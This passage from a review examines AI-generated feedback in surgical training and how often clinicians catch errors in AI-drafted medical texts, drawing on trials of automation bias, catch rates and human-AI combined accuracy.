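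Drawing on both trials, the researchers recommend that experts first explain what the operation is meant to achieve and use the AI's error data in later sessions. A beginner who hears only that the suction is too strong may reduce it without understanding which tissue needs protecting. This order is the reverse of the one in radiology, where the AI goes first. Students may welcome a combination of expert and AI teaching. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (2022), 22 of the 23 students who had learned from an AI tutor said they would prefer to have both.

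*Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese trial that used AI measurements to help teach novice surgeons learning to remove gallbladders from real patients through small incisions. According to Hanna's review, 18 surgeons each performed five supervised operations. Software analysed the videos and reported how long each step took, when the surgeons made critical cuts, and how well they exposed the structures that must be identified before cutting. One group discussed these reports in 30-minute coaching sessions after surgery, while the other studied alone.

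The coached surgeons improved more in both performance and safety. This is more persuasive than a simulator score because the operations were real, but the coached group had both an AI report and a coach, and the other group had neither. A coach who had simply watched the video might have achieved as much. The AI may still have made the coaching practical by sparing the coach from watching whole operations, but a comparison with solitary study can't show that. *An artificial intelligence-enhanced coaching mode* describes how the researchers have since extended the programme to a much harder operation on the pancreas.

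### Advice written from video

To draft surgical feedback as it would a radiology report, an AI system has to turn video of an operation into comments a trainer might make. Nasriddinov, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback*, using ten-second video clips and the same collection of 4,210 remarks.

They first had GPT-4o give advice based on frames from the video and a description of the operation and the current task. An LLM judge compared each piece of advice with what the trainer had said at that moment. It gave 1 point for advice that was unsafe or the opposite of the trainer's, 3 for advice that captured the trainer's intention but might lack detail, and 5 for a nearly exact match. The average score was only 2.17.

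The team then trained another model to identify which instrument was doing what to which tissue. They took the training examples from what the trainers had said. For instance, an instruction to pull back gently on the peritoneum (the lining of the abdomen) with a grasper contains an instrument, an action and a tissue. The model also tracked how the instruments moved. It identified the instrument and the tissue fairly well (AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.79) but was much weaker on the action (0.63), which is often what a trainer wants to correct. GPT-4o then used the model's three answers to write one to three sentences of advice.

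| Information given to GPT-4o | Clips | Average score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, operation and task | 1,405 | 2.17 | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| Instrument, action and tissue added | 1,405 | 2.33 | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| The same, but only clips where the model was confident | 307 | 2.44 | 42.0% | 2.9% |

In the fairer comparison, which uses all the clips, the share of admissible advice (a score of 3 or more) rose from 21% to 33%. The paper's headline result is a doubling from 21% to 42%, but the 42% excludes almost four fifths of the clips. The remaining clips may have been easier, in which case GPT-4o would also have done better on them without the extra information.

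Leaving the doubtful clips out of the full set of 1,405 would still help a surgeon who had to check the drafts. It would reduce the number of poor drafts from about 946 to 178, but also the number of admissible ones from about 459 to 129. Either way, most drafts would need substantial correction, whereas radiologists found 79% of MAIRA-X's chest X-ray drafts acceptable without changes. The standards were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that surgical drafting is at a much earlier stage.

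Some of the low scores may be unfair. Two good trainers could react differently to the same clip, just as two doctors answer the same patient differently, and the judge had only one trainer's comments to go on. In another way the test was too easy, because every clip came from a moment when a trainer had spoken, so the software never had to decide whether the trainee needed advice.

Of 1,365 pieces of advice, 37 scored 1. In 31 of those cases, the trainer had told the trainee to stop or not to do something. The structured input records the instrument, the action and the tissue, but not whether the trainer was warning against the action. A warning not to burn a vessel can therefore turn into advice to burn it. An experienced surgeon who saw the video would probably notice the error at once, but a trainee practising alone might follow the advice. Nasriddinov and colleagues propose adding a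 label for prohibitions.

Even with better drafts, a surgeon could hardly check them during an operation. Trainers made about 130 remarks per case, and saying eight words takes less time than reading and approving them. Drafting makes more sense after the operation, when a surgeon could review the video with a list of suggested comments, a use Nasriddinov's team also sees for its system. A surgeon who currently gives no written feedback would be doing extra work, so the benefit would have to come from better learning rather than time saved.

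### Feedback that no surgeon edits

Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition*, tested unedited AI feedback on 12 medical students practising stitches on an artificial skin board. Software tracked the students' hands on video and measured how far each palm was turned and the gap between the thumb and index finger. It compared these measurements with the averages of five experts and picked out the three largest differences.

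Half the students saw short expert clips of the relevant movements, each with a sentence explaining how their own hand movements differed. The other half saw an expert place a complete stitch, with no explanation. After the feedback, the students with AI explanations moved closer to the expert averages and the others moved further away, but the results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.25). Both groups became more confident and found the task less demanding.

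The study was too small to show much either way. If the true effect were as large as the one observed, a trial would need about 60 students, five times as many, to have a good chance of detecting it. The study also measured whether the students' hands looked more like the experts', not whether their stitches were better.

A surgeon could have improved the templated sentences considerably. Students were told, for example, that their right hand's orientation had "higher average values than experts" while they were laying a knot. A higher value means the palm faces further down, so an instructor might have said "turn your palm up a little". An instructor could also have left out differences that didn't matter. The study had no group with edited feedback, so it doesn't show how much such edits would have helped.

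The review *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills* (2026) describes another study with a more encouraging result, in which AI feedback improved needle handling among trainees who started with lower scores. Weaker trainees may gain more from simple corrections, though people who start with low scores tend to improve on a second attempt anyway.

Newer systems let trainees ask questions. *An Integrated Video-AI Platform for Action-Level Microanastomosis Training and Performance Feedback* (Meng and Donoho, 2026) describes a system for trainees practising how to join tiny blood vessels under a microscope. Software divides the video into actions such as cutting and knot tying, tracks the instruments and grades five aspects of the performance as poor, moderate or good. An LLM then uses these results, without access to the video, to answer the trainee's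 questions. It is instructed to keep measured facts separate from general advice.

This should make it harder for the LLM to invent things, but any error in the measurements carries over into its answers. The grades matched those of two neurosurgeons 76% of the time on average, but only 63% of the time for the quality of knot tying, so a trainee who asks why their knots were "moderate" may get a clear explanation of a wrong grade. The live display also measures speed in pixels, so the same movement seems faster when the microscope is zoomed in. Meng and Donoho intend the system for use under expert supervision, and say they haven't tested whether the LLM's answers are correct or help anyone learn.

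Consistent grades can also be uninformative. Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, photographed wounds that five eye-surgery residents had stitched in pig tissue before and after a course. General-purpose models rated the photographs consistently but did not detect the training-related improvement. This was only a small pilot, but a trainee who relied on such ratings might conclude that the practice had been useless.

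### How close surgical training has come to drafting

The table shows what each system gave its users, what an instructor did with it, and how the researchers tested learning.

| Study | AI output | Instructor's part | Test of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giglio and colleagues, personal advice | Alerts about errors | Gave advice in their own words | Simulated tumour, same day |
| Wu and colleagues | Report on the operation | Discussed it with the surgeon | Later gallbladder operations |
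| Nasriddinov and colleagues | Written advice | None | None |
| Gomez and colleagues | Template sentences and clips | None | Two more practice trials |
| Meng and Donoho | Grades and answers to questions | None in the tests of the software | None |

Two studies measured learning when an instructor used the AI's output, and in both the AI supplied alerts or reports rather than finished advice. Where AI wrote the advice, no surgeon edited it before it reached a trainee. These studies therefore support giving instructors better measurements, at least for beginners, but provide almost no evidence about giving them drafts to correct.

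The instructors in Giglio's and Wu's studies also had a different job from a radiologist who checks a report. The AI gave them an observation, such as too much force, and they had to decide what to say about it. This required them to think about the trainee and left less room for automation bias than approving a finished paragraph would. An instructor could still accept a false alert, and neither trial reports how often the AI's observations were wrong or whether the instructors noticed. The better results with personal advice therefore don't show that surgeons catch an AI's mistakes.

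The wider research is just as far from everyday surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2025) reviewed 37 studies of AI for skill assessment and training. Only about five used material from real operations, and three included validation at other centres. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026), most research has measured technical skill in simulators rather than whether trainees taught this way later operate more safely, which is what matters to patients. Wu's study of 18 surgeons is an exception, but serious complications of gallbladder surgery are too rare for its roughly 90 operations to show whether coaching prevents them.

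## Do clinicians catch the errors in AI drafts?

In the few studies of written drafts that have measured it, clinicians caught between about a quarter and four fifths of the AI's errors, depending largely on the kind of error. Studies rarely report this because researchers have to know where the errors are. They can plant errors before the clinician sees the draft, or compare the draft, the source and the final text afterwards. The surgical trials don't report how often instructors noticed the AI's mistakes.

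### Four flawed drafts out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues published the best-known test in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft. The physicians could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious errors in four of the drafts. One had a typo in a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

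On average, the physicians left the error in two thirds of these drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, five noticed the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four errors. Two thirds of 20 is just over 13, so the average is close to the minimum and the four errors can't have differed much in difficulty. The physicians therefore missed a medical emergency about as often as a misspelt drug name.

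Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft without any edits. About another quarter changed something but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits would wrongly conclude that these physicians had reviewed the drafts carefully. The physicians also didn't seem to realize how much they had missed, since 15 of the 20 agreed in a survey afterwards that the drafts were safe to use.

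All 20 physicians had drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without one, for example by taking the child's illness for a stomach bug. The patients were also fictitious, and a physician may read more carefully when a real child is ill. But the result is hard to dismiss, because at least two of the errors concerned warning signs in the patient's own message, which the physician had to read anyway.

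### Errors in children's discharge papers

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomized trial from October 2026 that tested clinicians on real patients and on mistakes the model made by itself. A paediatric emergency department randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to two groups. Staff assembled the discharge papers from standard templates for one group, and started from a draft by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers for the other. The analysis covers 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

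Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the record didn't support (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly (27%). Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, if the model misread the same abbreviation in several children's notes, the 22 wrong expansions amount to fewer separate mistakes.

The clinicians corrected 24 of these 44 errors and left 20 in the final texts. Reviewers judged that none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records was seriously consequential. This suggests that the typical error is not serious, but the trial was too small to reveal much about rare and dangerous ones. Even if 5% of all records written from AI drafts contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would have about a one in 20 chance of including none of those records.

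The drafts brought no measurable benefit to the families, who understood the child's diagnosis and care equally well in both groups.

### Why some errors stand out

A clinician who signs a child's discharge papers has usually just seen the child, so a draft that mentions an allergy nobody discussed conflicts with what they remember. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that belongs in the text. Suppose a colleague's note says that a child received "MS", meaning morphine sulfate, and the draft says "magnesium sulfate". Emergency departments use both drugs, so the sentence reads normally. The clinician may even misread "magnesium" as "morphine". To find the mistake, they would have to go back to the note and work out what "MS" meant.

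Physicians could check the source much more easily in Biro's experiment, because the signs of ketoacidosis were in the patient's message. But the draft's explanation, a stomach bug, fitted some of those signs, since ketoacidosis also often causes vomiting and stomach pain. Physicians may fail to think of another diagnosis once an answer seems plausible, which Medical Economics lists among the possible reasons for the misses. Reading the message and forming an opinion before looking at the draft would give a physician some protection, because one who reads the draft first, or reads both quickly, may look only for confirmation.

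Clinicians therefore catch an error most easily when it contradicts something they already have in mind, such as a memory of the visit or an independent diagnosis. Clumsy wording can also alert them, but it is rare in LLM drafts and was more common in those from older software.

### Who corrected the dictated notes?

The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from speech recognition. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) found the drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% that O'Kane and colleagues cite. They compared each version of 217 notes by 144 physicians in Massachusetts and Colorado with a careful new transcript of the recording.

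A professional transcriptionist corrected the software's text for each note, and then the physician who had dictated the note checked and signed it.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

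The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the physicians removed 49% of those left (a net figure, since they may also have added some). The physicians' figure is the better guide to AI drafts, because usually no transcriptionist corrects an AI draft before the doctor sees it. It is higher than the catch rate in Biro's experiment, but much lower than the overall drop from 63.6% to 7.8% suggests.

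The physicians had the advantage of knowing what they had meant to say, although they typically signed about a day after the text came back. Their job was harder than the transcriptionists' in one respect. The transcriptionists had already removed most of the obvious speech recognition errors, such as "cereal" for "serial", so those that remained were more likely to look like normal medical prose. In one case, a physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

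People overlook errors even when they have the correct text in front of them. Two trained annotators independently marked errors in some of the study's notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were trivial, but a busy clinician who is also thinking about the patient is unlikely to do better.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

Radiology has a longer history of such experiments, but most tested a category or a mark on the image instead of a written draft. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust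 them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The two readings were at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the program marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel. The table shows how readers with different levels of experience responded in the two studies.

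| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Harmless vessels rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI | The same vessels, with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Experience helped in both studies. Very experienced radiologists still rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong, whereas the false marks had no visible effect on the three most experienced readers of the brain scans. Three readers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the tasks also differed. A radiologist can see that a marked vessel is a loop, but a suggested mammogram category applies to the whole examination, and neighbouring categories may differ only by a judgement about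 how worrying something looks.

The mammography figures probably overstate the harm somewhat. Dratsch's team compared readings made with correct AI suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so the radiologists might have made some of the errors anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and had a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences.

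The real program both helped and misled Kim's readers. The inexperienced ones found 69% of the true aneurysms without AI and 100% with it. But they also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 falsely marked vessels, compared with 9 without the marks. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on a mark they doubted, for fear of legal trouble, so an error can lead to follow-up even after a clinician has recognized it.

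*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which breast-imaging residents saw AI risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. The equivalent in a radiology report would be correct findings followed by the wrong recommendation.

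### Cancers without a mark

Many readers in Kim's study worried little about aneurysms the program might miss, because they assumed its makers had designed it to miss very few. A mammography study published in July 2026 suggests that such confidence can be dangerous. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham used cameras to track the eyes of ten readers as they interpreted 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software that marked suspicious areas.

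In the 14 cases where the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They had already seen the same images once, so practice should, if anything, have helped them the second time. They also fixated on these images slightly less often and slightly more briefly. They seem to have taken the missing flag as a sign that there was less to look for.

But in 14 cases where the AI had marked healthy tissue, the share that readers correctly called normal rose from 21% to 39%. The software showed a suspicion score next to each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about tissue they would otherwise have found worrying.

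This study is small and has an unnaturally large number of AI errors. Its advantage over Biro's and Dratsch's is that the same people also read the same cases unaided, which makes it possible to separate errors that are hard for anyone to see from errors that people overlook because of the AI. The readers missed 29% of these cancers on their own and 61% with the AI.

### From a mark to a whole draft

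A draft contains more claims than a mark or a category, and they are harder to check. A chest X-ray draft may contain a dozen statements, many of them about absent findings, without showing which part of the image each is based on. Sánchez suggests that clinicians can easily check a mark by inspecting the marked region, whereas checking a fluent conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the experienced readers handled the false aneurysm marks so well.

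Dratsch's radiologists also had to enter a category themselves for every mammogram, whereas a wrong sentence in a draft goes into the record unless the clinician removes it.

For these reasons, the percentages from the imaging experiments can't be used directly as the catch rate for radiologists checking AI drafts. The Nottingham result is probably the most relevant, because a draft that omits a tumour resembles a mammogram with no mark on it. If anything, a draft that states "no suspicious lesion" is more reassuring than a missing mark.

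Experiments with written advice have had similar results to those with images. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult an LLM's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions, and this group reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so such training doesn't fully protect doctors from being misled. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group.

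Another experiment that Sánchez cites gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. An attending who checks a resident's report may be similarly tempted to agree, so part of the problem predates AI.

### How many errors does a clinician have to catch?

Whether a given catch rate is good enough depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how often clinicians are wrong without them. Let *d* be the share of drafts with a serious error, *c* the catch rate, and *n* the share of texts in which the clinician adds a serious error of their own, for example by deleting a true finding. If no draft has more than one serious error, the earlier sum for errors in final texts becomes

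final error rate = *d*(1 − *c*) + *n*

Drafting makes the final texts safer only if this is lower than *u*, the error rate of clinicians who write without a draft. The catch rate therefore has to satisfy

*c* > 1 − (*u* − *n*) ÷ *d*

Suppose that 2% of AI drafts contain a serious error, that clinicians make one in 1% of the texts they write alone, and that they add none while editing. In 10,000 texts, the drafts would contain 200 serious errors and the texts clinicians write alone would contain 100. Reviewers would have to catch more than 100 of the 200, a catch rate above 50%, for the edited drafts to have fewer serious errors than the clinicians' own texts. If editing adds errors to 0.2% of the texts, they would have to catch more than 120, a rate above 60%.

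The next table applies the catch rates from the studies to these imaginary drafts, again with no added errors.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Final error rate if *d* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatric trial, wrong abbreviations | 27% | 1.5% |
| Biro's physicians, patient messages | 33% | 1.3% |
| Nottingham readers, cancers the AI missed | 39% | 1.2% |
| Zhou's physicians, dictated notes | 49% | 1.0% |
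| Paediatric trial, unsupported additions | 82% | 0.4% |

Only the last row is clearly better than the 1% that clinicians would achieve alone. The comparison is rough, because the studies involved different tasks and many of the paediatric errors were minor. Still, it shows that a check can remove a third or nearly half of the errors and leave patients no better off than if the AI had written nothing.

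Real values of *d* and *u* for the same task are hard to find, but the Mayo Clinic's test of MAIRA-X provides both. Senior radiologists confirmed critical errors in 3.1% of drafts and 1.2% of original reports. At those rates, radiologists would need to catch more than 61% of the critical errors in the drafts to end up with fewer than in the original reports. At the first-round rates (4.6% and 3.0%), they would need to catch more than 35%. The drafts were identical in both rounds, so the required catch rate depends heavily on what counts as a critical error.

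For written summaries, the error rate depends even more on what counts as an error. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), only 33% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits were free of errors, but just three errors had the potential to cause permanent harm or worse. The value of *d* is therefore 67% if every error counts, and no more than 3% if only those three do. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same choice arises with newer ones. O'Kane and colleagues report a stricter count for AI scribes, with invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. Of those sentences, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. If these more serious errors were spread at random, about one in eight 20-sentence notes would contain one.

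A hospital therefore needs to use the same standard to count errors in AI drafts and in its clinicians' unaided work. Otherwise it may count every error in the drafts but only the serious ones in the clinicians' work, or the reverse.

### When errors become rare

Better models should lower *d*, which means fewer errors in the final texts as long as *c* stays the same. But *c* may fall as *d* falls, for at least three reasons.

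One is attention, because people find it hard to keep searching for something they almost never find. A radiologist who checks 100 drafts a day would encounter two serious errors a day if 2% of drafts contained one, but only one every two working weeks if 0.1% did. Biro and colleagues suggest that this affected even their short experiment, in which most of the 18 drafts were sound. They note that complacency tends to increase with a system's reliability.

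Clinicians may also demand stronger evidence before they overrule a draft that is usually right. In a hypothetical set of X-rays, the draft says there is no pneumothorax, but the radiologist sometimes sees a faint line near the top of the lung. The line appears in 90% of the cases where the draft is wrong and in 5% of the cases where it is right, because a fold of skin can look similar. If 10% of the drafts are wrong, two out of three such lines indicate a pneumothorax. If only 1% are wrong, about 15% do. A radiologist who has learned from experience would correct the draft from the less accurate model but might leave the more accurate model's draft alone, even when the image looks the same and the radiologist is just as attentive.

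*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a related concern about software that sorts mammograms by risk. If this sorting changes the share of cancers in a reading list, radiologists may unconsciously change how suspicious an image has to look before they act on it.

The third reason is that better models may stop making the obvious errors first, so the ones that remain are harder to see. Suppose a new model in the paediatric trial made no unsupported additions but still got 22 abbreviations wrong, and the clinicians checked exactly as they had before. Errors in the drafts would halve, from 44 to 22, but errors in the final texts would fall only from 20 to 16. The catch rate would also halve, from 55% to 27%, because the easy errors would be gone.

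The patients in this example are still slightly better off, because a falling catch rate makes the final texts worse only if it outweighs the improvement in the drafts. When the draft error rate halves, a team that used to catch 80% of errors lets more through than before if its catch rate drops below 60%. A team that caught only half would let through no more than before even if it stopped checking altogether. Relaxing is therefore riskiest for the most careful reviewers. Once the drafts contain fewer serious errors than clinicians' own work, using them leads to fewer serious errors at any catch rate, provided that editing adds none.

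Until then, it matters how fast the catch rate falls as errors become rarer, and none of these experiments measured that. Each used a single, high error rate. Errors affected 4 of Biro's 18 drafts, 12 of Dratsch's 40 test mammograms, and about half of the cases in the aneurysm and Nottingham studies. If rare errors are harder to catch, clinicians in ordinary practice probably catch fewer than these participants did, though knowing the patient and being responsible for the outcome may help them catch more. A realistic test would be slow because, at an error rate of 2%, each of Biro's physicians would have had to answer about 200 messages, instead of 18, to see four flawed drafts.

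## Is a checked draft better than the AI or the clinician alone?

Clinicians who start from AI drafts usually do at least as well as those who write alone, but it is much less clear that their edits improve the drafts. To test both points, a study needs a text that a clinician wrote alone, an unedited AI draft, and a clinician-edited draft for each case. Researchers can then compare the edited draft with the clinician's own text to see whether the AI helps the clinician, and with the unedited draft to see whether the edits improve it.

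Most studies don't score the unedited draft. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 included a score for the AI alone.

In medicine, leaving out the comparison with AI alone is partly deliberate. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, which also fits regulators' demands for human oversight. This makes sense if a clinician has to sign every text anyway, but a hospital that pays clinicians to check drafts also has reason to ask what the checking achieves. The Northwestern and Aidoc studies can't show this because they compared only signed reports. Mayo's test of MAIRA-X can't either, because it included unedited drafts but no edited ones.

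### Fifty discharge notes, written three ways

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, compared discharge notes written by physicians, drafted by AI, and drafted by AI then edited by physicians at a hospital in Seoul. They trained a small LLM further on 592 of the emergency department's cases and ran it on the hospital's own computers. Six emergency physicians then wrote notes for 50 other past cases without AI. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same 50 cases. Three other emergency physicians scored all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind each one was.

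| | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Median time for the physician | 69.5 s | none | 32 s |

The edited drafts beat the handwritten notes on every score and took less than half the time. The unedited drafts, shown in the middle column, also beat the handwritten notes on everything except conciseness, so the results are not a clear success for dividing the work between AI and clinician. Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and slightly less correct, and did not change their usefulness. For patients who had also needed a specialist, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited ones.

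It is uncertain whether the edits made the notes less correct. Each rater saw the same 50 drafts six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have recognized them. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time a rater saw each case, the edited and unedited drafts differed only in conciseness. That analysis used a sixth of the ratings, so it could have missed a small loss in correctness. The raters also agreed less about correctness than about anything else they rated (intraclass correlation 0.39).

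Average scores can also hide the errors that matter most. An audit of the 50 drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians deleted this, but the least experienced left it in. Even if every rater had lowered that draft's correctness score from 5 to 1 because of the error, the average across the 50 drafts would have fallen by only 0.08. A few trivial slips in other notes would cancel out the gain in the average from deleting it.

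The audit also found six omissions. The physicians had left out the same items in 21 of their 36 handwritten notes on those cases, so Song and colleagues consider the omissions minor.

The physicians worked from the records of past patients. Doctors who have just treated a patient know whether they put on a splint, so their edits may be more useful in ordinary practice than they were here. The physicians also always wrote notes by hand before they edited the drafts. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement in the edited notes and in the time they took, but it can't explain the high scores of the unedited drafts. A company that helped to fund the study supplied those drafts and recorded the times, but took no part in the rating.

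### Good advice, same accuracy

A much larger experiment gave radiologists an AI system's predictions instead of a draft. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each possible abnormality. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers.

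The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. But showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, and they took 4% longer. Giving them the clinical history, which the AI never received, brought their assessments 4% closer to the reference answers.

The radiologists did use the AI's predictions, which narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. They did better when the AI gave a very low probability of disease and worse when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight and treating it as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image.

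Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a faint haze in the lung and estimates a 30% chance that the patient has it. The AI also predicts 30%, based on the same haze. Its prediction adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 30%.

A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will count the haze twice. A chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 30% means odds of 3 to 7, so the haze multiplies the odds by 3.86. Counting it twice gives

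odds = 1/9 × 3.86 × 3.86 = 1.65

or a chance of 62%. In the model that best fitted the experiment, radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight (0.26) and their own opinion slightly less than full weight (0.88). In this example, that would lead them to about 40%. The low weight limits the harm from double counting, but it also wastes the prediction when the AI has detected something the radiologist overlooked.

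Better use of the AI's advice could have improved the results, though not by much. Statistically combining the radiologists' own estimates with the AI's gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people use AI recommendations, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight, although it was often more accurate than they were.

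These results are consistent with Dratsch's mammography experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, because people can give advice too little weight on average and still follow it in the wrong cases. Agarwal's radiologists also had to enter their own probability for each abnormality, so they probably gave the predictions less weight than they would give a ready-made draft. That would reduce both the harm from wrong predictions and the benefit from correct ones.

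### Readers who misjudge their own accuracy

The effect of the AI varied between radiologists, and 48% of them improved with it. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the participants and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

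Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the public Collab-CXR data from all 227 radiologists. The ABCs are ability, beliefs and calibration. Ability is how often a radiologist is right without AI, beliefs are how confident they are in their answers, and calibration is how closely their average confidence matches their accuracy. For example, a radiologist who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

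By Martin's measure, average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more, presumably because they had more mistakes to correct. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 percentage points more.

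Clinicians who misjudge their own accuracy don't know when to defer to the AI. Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 of 100 cases and a radiologist in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases, and the AI will be right in 18 of those. If the radiologist believes they are right 95% of the time, they will expect to be right in about two thirds of the disagreements. They will keep their own answers and stay at 80%, when following the AI would give 90%. Underconfidence can also lower accuracy. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time but believes it is only 80% will defer to the AI and drop to 90%.

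This explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is fragile. The association with calibration was no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration, or when he included only readings with a clinical history, which radiologists normally have. A hospital could not use this result to choose who should check drafts, but it does suggest that telling clinicians how accurate the AI is may not be enough if they don't know how accurate they are themselves.

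### When the combination does worse

The pattern in Agarwal's experiment is common outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 with results for people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

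Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research team ran the same experiment with different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

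People who know birds can probably tell when the AI is wrong about one, but people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones also can't tell when to trust the AI.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or image, it did better by 0.19, although this gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Checking a medical draft involves both kinds of task, because a physician may shorten a rambling paragraph, which is creating, and judge whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which is deciding. The Seoul physicians made the drafts more concise but not more correct, which fits this distinction, though one study can't confirm it.

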